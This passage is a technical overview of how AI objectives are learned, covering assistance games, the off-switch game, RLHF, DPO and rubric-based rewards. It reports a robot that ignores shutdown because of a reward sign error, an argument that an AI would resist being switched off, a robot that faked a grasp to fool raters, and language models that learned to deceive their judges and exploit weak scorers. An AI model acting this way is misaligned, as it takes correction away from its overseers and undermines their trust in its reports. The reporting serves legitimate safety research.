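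AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A tree search, similar to the one in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to try out possible moves. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the moves the search selects.

The method also needs a simulated human for the assistant to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained a model to imitate them. On its own the model built more slowly than real people, so they combined it with search. The table shows how different assistants did with this simulated human.

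| Assistant | Human building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. The researchers did not compare it with an assistant fully trained on human feedback, because that method is hard to apply when a single action may be as small as a step to the left.

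The objective in this experiment was completely written down. The training software had the blueprint and could count the wrong blocks. Only the assistant didn't have the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a large collection of task descriptions, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete. The second model's judgment would replace the block count.

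Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games at Berkeley, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that they were never widely adopted. By 2022, developers usually took a much cruder approach. They trained a reward model on human preferences and then trained a network against it, with no human acting alongside. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models.

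### People who are still learning what they like

Assistance games normally assume that the human knows θ, but many people can't tell whether they like durian until they have tried it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she likes. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them.

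They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find her best option by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from doing so is at most 1 more than her own. But in general the observer can learn nothing else about her preferences. If she always orders thrillers from a film service, she may hate comedies or like them just as much, and observing her for longer won't reveal which.

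The results are better for a learner who keeps choosing noisily while her estimates of the rewards improve. The observer can then estimate the reward gaps from how often she picks each option, as with the walker's two routes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's estimates approach the true rewards if she learns fast enough and keeps trying every option. The observer again has to know β, and the researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the real limits of human reasoning.

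A robot that acts on such inferences can also interfere with people learning their own preferences. Chan's *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes a game in which a person suggests an action, the robot chooses one, and the person experiences the result. For example, a diner might ask for pasta because she has never tasted curry. If the robot treats her requests as settled preferences, it will keep serving pasta, and she will never find out whether she prefers curry. Chan and his colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of learner, a robot can avoid this by continuing to try every option, but less and less often.

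### Errors in the written parts

A person still has to specify the set of possible rewards, the prior and the model of the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the effect that one wrong sign in the reward can have. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 0.1 probability that the programmers typed 2 + 52θ by mistake.

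The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5 percent of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because although the robot is still uncertain about θ, it calculates that stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2 for every value of θ.

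If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This earns 0.9 on average. The human loses this protection if the robot can find a way to avoid the shutdown button. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, carefully checked piece of code rather than on the whole reward model being right.

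### When deference runs out

Even without a programming error, a robot may have a better option than waiting. In the off-switch example, waiting earned 6 with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, study her until it knows whether the plan is good, and then decide. It would earn 7 minus any loss from studying her, so it would do this if that loss were below 1. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges the problem, since its analysis assumes that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch.

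This may do little harm if the robot ends up with the right reward. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It will ask for their favourite colour, but it will not let them switch it off, because every reward it considers possible favours paperclips. The post includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of most of the work on assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that an AI stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is not yet certain. If it can predict that point, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

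Russell replies that an AI could be so sure about paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. Continuing to observe people is also an action, so the AI should ask before doing it unless the observation is sure to be harmless. The prior doesn't have to be perfect. If the AI maximised a reward that gave people 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without it.

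Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he expects any rule people can currently state to end up far from those values, and he expects the finished system not to let anyone correct the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

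A broad prior answers the paperclip example, but it does not deal with a wrong model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour can support opposite rewards, depending on which actions count as mistakes. An AI that treats protests as panic will learn little from them, however many rewards it considers. Carey adds that reasoning about all possible rewards and worlds is computationally intractable, so designers must use approximations, which can also be wrong. In the off-switch example, the robot stopped giving the person a choice when it was 95 percent sure of its plan. If that figure came from a faulty prior, the robot would override her when she was right to object.

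## Learning a reward from comparisons

A person who cannot demonstrate a task or write a reward for it may still be able to tell which of two attempts is better. Preference learning relies on this ability, and developers of language models chose this method over assistance games. As in the backflip experiment, a reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs and then supplies the reward.

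### Why people compare instead of scoring

Someone would have to steer a simulated one-legged robot's joints to demonstrate a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot has turned over. A backflip is also hard to write as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward that its researchers wrote by hand. It multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that grows with the robot's height and two other quantities. The researchers spent two hours writing this reward, and the飞flips it produced were much less elegant than those the robot learned from comparisons.

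Scores need a scale that stays the same from one output to the next. A teacher who gives the first essay 7 out of 10 has to hold the fiftieth to the same standard, but she can compare two essays without remembering any others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

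A comparison carries less information than a score, so one experiment tested whether using comparisons makes training worse. A program that knew the true reward gave the reward model either the total reward for each video clip or only which clip of a pair was better. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

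### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula is also the noisily rational model with a sharpness of 1, applied to a person's judgments instead of her actions.

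To fit the scores, training reduces a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer A to B, and write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is

−0.8·log σ(d) − 0.2·log σ(−d)

With no gap, the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3 it is 0.65, because the predicted probability of A is too high and the raters who chose B add a lot to the loss. The derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.8, which is zero when the model predicts 80 percent. The odds are then 4 to 1, so d = ln 4, or about 1.39, and the loss is 0.50.

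If 80 percent of raters also prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is 2.77. The model then predicts that 94 percent would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. In practice r is usually a neural network that reads the output, so it can also score outputs that no rater has seen.

When every rater prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two rewards grows. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability that a rater prefers A at 95 percent.

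### The backflip experiment

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work with deep neural networks. While reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase its predicted reward, their system sends a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that she cannot compare them. Meanwhile, the system keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far, which changes what the policy is trained to do next.

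The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random, though it seems a sensible way to ask fewer questions.

The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in the racing game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although the game gives points for passing them.

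Nobody can measure success at a backflip exactly, so the researchers also used standard tasks that have a reward, which they hid from the agent.

| Tasks | Human comparisons per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |

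Human feedback sometimes worked better than the true reward. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so it seldom scores. The raters favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm.

People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

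The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers gathered them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, resulting in endless rallies. An agent that explores badly may also never produce clips worth comparing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore had the agent imitate human players first, then used comparisons to improve on their play.

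### From video clips to language models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In 61 percent of cases, raters preferred its summaries to those written by the posts' authors. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the improvement. After a correction for length, raters' preference for the summaries from a version with 6.7 billion parameters was still about 65 percent.

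Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. They called the result InstructGPT, and it was the predecessor of ChatGPT. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and has three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
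2. For 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict these.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 requests, and the algorithm PPO increased the reward that the reward model gave to its answers.

The last step also includes a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first step, which serves as a reference. For a request x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

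r(x, y) − λ·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. If λ is 0.1 and the policy has become 1,000 times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the penalty is 0.69. That is half the reward gap that 80 percent agreement produces.

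Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to produce unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time.

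### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is cumbersome because developers have to train a separate reward model and then keep generating answers while the policy learns. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both steps by using the fact that the penalised objective has a closed-form solution.

For a single request, the objective is

Σ π(y)·[ r(y) − λ·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

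where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define a policy that starts from the reference and gives more weight to answers with a high reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ·log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ·log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective turns it into

λ·log Z − λ·KL(π, π*)

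The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence KL(π, π*) is lowest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give A or B, and the reward gap is ln 4 in favor of A. With λ = 1, the best policy gives A four times as often as B, which matches the 4 to 1 preference among raters. With λ = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with λ = 0.1 they are about a million to 1. A weak penalty can therefore make the majority's preferred answer almost the only one users see.

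Nobody can use the formula for π* directly, since Z is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ( λ·log( π(A)/π_ref(A) ) − λ·log( π(B)/π_ref(B) ) )

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes the negative logarithm of this probability as its loss, with the preferred answer as A. The loss is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the language model directly. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks them in the wrong order. In the example with λ = 1, the average loss is lowest when the policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, as with the penalised objective.

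In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as PPO for summarisation, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is also much simpler to implement and more stable.

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption that one score per answer explains every rater's choices, apart from random noise. It also usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which can go wrong when the policy's behaviour changes during training, as the endless rallies in Pong showed.

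### The written part of a learned objective

RLHF and DPO both learn an objective by minimizing a loss that is written down before training. The Bradley–Terry loss has a closed form and contains nothing about backflips or summaries, because that part of the objective comes entirely from the raters' choices.

People also write the raters' instructions, which affect the result. In one of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright. The robot then learned more from the raters than from a program that ranked the clips perfectly by the true reward. For cases where a user asks for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They say their method matches the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their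 contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

The written loss also determines what happens when raters disagree. The choice of loss is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail of curve fitting.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness. The contractors' preferences also had a good deal in common, since a reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of other contractors with 69.6 percent. But the Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as noise, even when people disagree because they want different things.

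Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users are too well off to qualify and find the information a nuisance, worth −1 point to each of them, while it is worth 20 points to each of the others. Showing it to everyone gains an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user. But the comparisons record only how many users prefer each answer, not how much they care. Because 80 percent prefer the answer without the information, the fitted reward is higher by ln 4 for leaving it out.

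Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if a reward model can give any score to any answer, the fitted reward ranks three or more answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 percent in the order B, C, A, where C is a clumsy paraphrase of B. B's count is 70 percent and A's is 60 percent, so the reward ranks B first, although A would rank first if C were removed.

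| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. Without the paraphrase, A would have won. This matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. The supporters of A could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 40 percent.

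A designer might be happy with the Borda count, since it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, adds that critics of the rule think it favours bland answers. The survey also describes a failure that real reward models can have but the Borda count does not. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so a change that improves its fit to one comparison can worsen its fit to another. Researchers have constructed cases in which such a model gives the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

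The survey describes several remedies. One is to give less weight to answers that have many near-copies. This provably limits the effect of paraphrases, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies. Another remedy is to ask each person for more than one comparison. If everyone makes only one, a group that doesn't care about the choice looks the same as a group split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such groups apart.

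Developers can also use several rewards instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the raters' split, so that four out of five might score A higher and the fifth B. A system could then show users both answers, or choose between them at random in those proportions. Other methods estimate a separate reward for each user from a few comparisons. This would let the college chatbot tell the right students about the grant, but it could also narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already have.

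Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that learns one reward for each value on a list, and then the weight each person gives to each value. The method can therefore represent two people who agree on what counts as a safe route but disagree about how much safety matters. They tested it only in simulations of firefighting and route choice, and somebody has to supply the list of values.

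### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include a student's income and the instructions the rater received. In a public dataset they studied, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model receives only the answers and the choice, not the standard the rater applied.

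The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each request had one safe answer and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often the models scored the harmful answer higher.

| Training data and method | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
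| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A harmful answer to a jailbreak tends to have a wide range, because it looks good to someone judging helpfulness and bad to someone judging harm. The researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its range, so an answer had to do reasonably well by both standards. Without this scoring rule, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

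### Cycles and incomparable options

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

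Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. It does this without scores. In the circular case, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that answer, so it would choose A in the example with the paraphrase. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because most users prefer not to see it.

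Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much user satisfaction can be lost by methods that learn from comparisons. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users choose between answers with some randomness, which decreases as a parameter β increases. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning reaches this limit, so for β = 10 it always achieves at least about a fifth of the best possible average.

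For RLHF and DPO, the distortion is at least about β without a KL penalty and can grow exponentially with β when there is one. These are worst cases over all possible groups of users, so they don't measure how much satisfaction the users of an actual chatbot lose.

A person comparing two drives may consider neither better overall, for example when one is faster and the other safer. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer "incomparable" as evidence that two objectives conflict. Its model scores each drive separately for speed and safety. It predicts a clear preference when one drive is much better on both, and "incomparable" when each drive is much better on one. This avoids assuming that every pair of experiences can be ranked.

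The extra answer makes training harder. Drago and colleagues proved that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves in this way can have a loss that is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the score differences. Gradient descent may therefore settle on scores that are not the best fit. The method also produces a range of policies that balance speed and safety differently, and someone still has to pick one.

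### Outputs that raters misjudge

All these remedies assume that people can see what they are judging. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and the raters approved. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

Text can mislead raters too. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier project on summaries, the raters rated the model's summaries highly while the researchers considered them fairly poor. In their own project, they gave the raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This works if the researchers can recognise a good summary themselves, but it doesn't prevent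 mistakes that they share with the raters.

More comparisons would not have exposed the robot's trick, because anyone watching through the same camera would have seen a hand that seemed to be holding the object. The reward model would have learned from their agreement to reward the trick.

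## From automatic checks to written criteria scored by a model

A program that read the positions of the hand and the object from the simulator would have shown that the robot was not grasping anything. When such a check exists, developers can use its result as the reward, known as a verifiable reward. For tasks without one, developers increasingly write criteria in ordinary language and have a language model decide whether an output meets them.

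### Rewards from automatic checks

For a mathematics problem, the training software compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the reward can be the share of unit tests that the model's code passes. For a formal proof, the model writes each step in a language that a proof checker can read, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The developers do not have to show the model how to solve any of these problems.

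Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it in 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1, which matched the leading models of the time at a fairly low cost. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, for example, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used RLVR to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 simple Python problems, and its average reward on 90 other problems rose from 0.49 to 0.88. By September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) were calling RLVR the method of choice for getting language models to reason, in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

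Even mathematics answers can be hard to check. A program that compares text will reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the stored answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Some mathematics tests avoid this by using only questions whose answer is a whole number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Unit tests can also pass faulty code, because a few tests cannot cover every input.

Most requests have no stored answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 56.4 percent of real use was open-ended, such as stories, advice and brainstorming. If someone asks what to do about a burn from a kettle, two good answers may have hardly a word in common. A program could search for "cool water", but it would also match "cool water does not help".

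### Constitutional AI

A language model can read the answer about the burn, so it can compare answers in place of the raters. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A language model reads a principle and two answers, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, just as they would on human comparisons. The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

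Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace today's rubric rewards back to constitutional AI. They point out that it used the same principles for every task. A principle about harm, for example, does little to help choose between two well-meant answers about a burn when only one mentions cooling it. More recent methods therefore use a separate list of criteria for each request.

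### A weighted sum of criteria

Such a list is called a rubric, after the marking schemes that teachers use. In its simplest form, each criterion is a yes-or-no question about the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls these criteria atomic, because the scorer decides whether an answer does something and not how well it does it. A language model decides each one, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the results into a reward:

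r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The value cⱼ is 1 if the scorer finds that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for common mistakes, which they call pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9, which is added when the answer avoids the mistake.

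The table applies these weights to three answers about the burn. Answer A recommends cool water and a painkiller, then ice. Answer B recommends cool water, warns against ice and explains when to see a doctor. Answer C covers everything except cooling the burn.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
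| Explains when to see a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests a painkiller | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not recommend ice | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.45** | **0.90** | **0.66** |

The weights add up to 2.9, so answer A scores 1.3/2.9, or 0.45. If training uses GRPO, the baseline is the group's average of 0.67. Answer B is 0.23 above the average and becomes more likely, while answer A is 0.22 below it and becomes less likely. Answer C is so close to the average that its probability hardly changes, even though it leaves out the most important step.

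A verifiable reward is a special case of this formula. It has a single criterion, and a program decides whether the answer meets it.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, then used language models to turn each answer into a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the rubric also requires the safer recommendation of about 150 units and an explanation of why doctors begin with a partial correction. A check on the final number alone would miss the explanation.

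The researchers used the rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with the same model trained using a judge that gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with the best rubric method led to scores up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than training with the 1-to-10 judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored the answers in both training and this test, so part of the gain may come from fitting its biases. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was up to 7 percent. This is better evidence of real improvement, because a judge's opinion about style cannot affect the result.

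A further experiment used HealthBench questions for both training and testing, which made it possible to compare model-written rubrics with the physicians' own.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
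| Rubrics from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |

The reference answers account for much of the improvement. Without them, rubrics did hardly better than a single score from a judge that could see a reference answer. One fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", also worked worse than a separate rubric for each question.

The weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8 percent in one test, compared with 37.2 percent for the full rubrics. In the best overall method, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, so it balanced the criteria itself instead of relying on a weighted sum.

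### Using programs where they work

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score answers to questions about images. They check each criterion with a program if possible and with a language model otherwise. If a question asks what time a clock shows, a language model finds the time in the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model does not see the correct time, because it might copy that instead of reading the answer. For other criteria, a language model judges the answer without seeing the image, because with the image it might work out the solution itself and give credit to an answer that never stated it.

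Their method also deals with the problem of answer C. An answer that fails an essential criterion scores 0, however well it does on the rest, so C would get 0 instead of 0.66. Averaged over 15 tests, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only with RLVR, depending on the training data. However, if every sampled answer fails an essential criterion, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

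Partial rewards can reduce this problem. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* trained a model to write small web applications. The method gives a reward of 0 for a wrong format or invalid code, 0.1 for valid code that would fail when run, and between 0.2 and 1 for a working application, depending on how well it meets the rubric. The evaluation also identifies the code that probably caused each failure. If the application scores below its group's average, training changes the probability of that code more than the rest. The trained model passed 41 percent of the tasks in one benchmark, 14 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning.

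### Models that judge their own outputs

A model may recognise a good story more reliably than it can write one. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several stories for the same request, compare them in pairs, and choose the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from.

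The researchers then used this ability for training. A model with 4 billion parameters writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as the plot. The reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons a story wins, so a story that beats five of the other seven earns 0.71. Every 100 steps, they add a criterion. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward and the older ones split the other half equally, so with four criteria, each older one counts for 1/6.

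The choice of 100 steps came from an experiment that trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept getting better on that criterion, but overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the objective before the model can exploit the old one much further.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, and preferred the trained model's 70.5 percent of the time. In a separate test with GPT-5.2 as judge, the trained model won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5 percent. Training needed no human ratings and no stronger model as a teacher, but Motwani and colleagues had to write the list of criteria themselves.

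### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes the judge a better source of rewards. They treated one large model's scores as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some reasoned first and others gave a score immediately. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the large model to a fairly similar degree.

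When the researchers trained other models using judges that did not reason, the training reward kept rising while the large model's scores began to fall. Rubrics written by the large model did not fix this. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores rose to very high levels.

But when the researchers read the answers, they found something the scores alone would not have revealed: the trained models had learned to deceive the judges. The deception also worked on judges not used in training. On a creative-writing test with GPT-4.1 as judge, a model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of comparisons and ranked above several leading models. A stronger judge had made the training reward harder to exploit, but the model learned to exploit a weakness that the stronger judge shared.

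### Exploiting a weak scorer

A rubric reward can go wrong because the scorer credits something the answer does not contain, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems. For both medical and science questions, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model with a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then scored the same answers using the same rubrics.

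Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training scorer had credited for the first time since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training scorer | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

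Most of what the models appeared to learn late in training with the weak scorer was therefore not real. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

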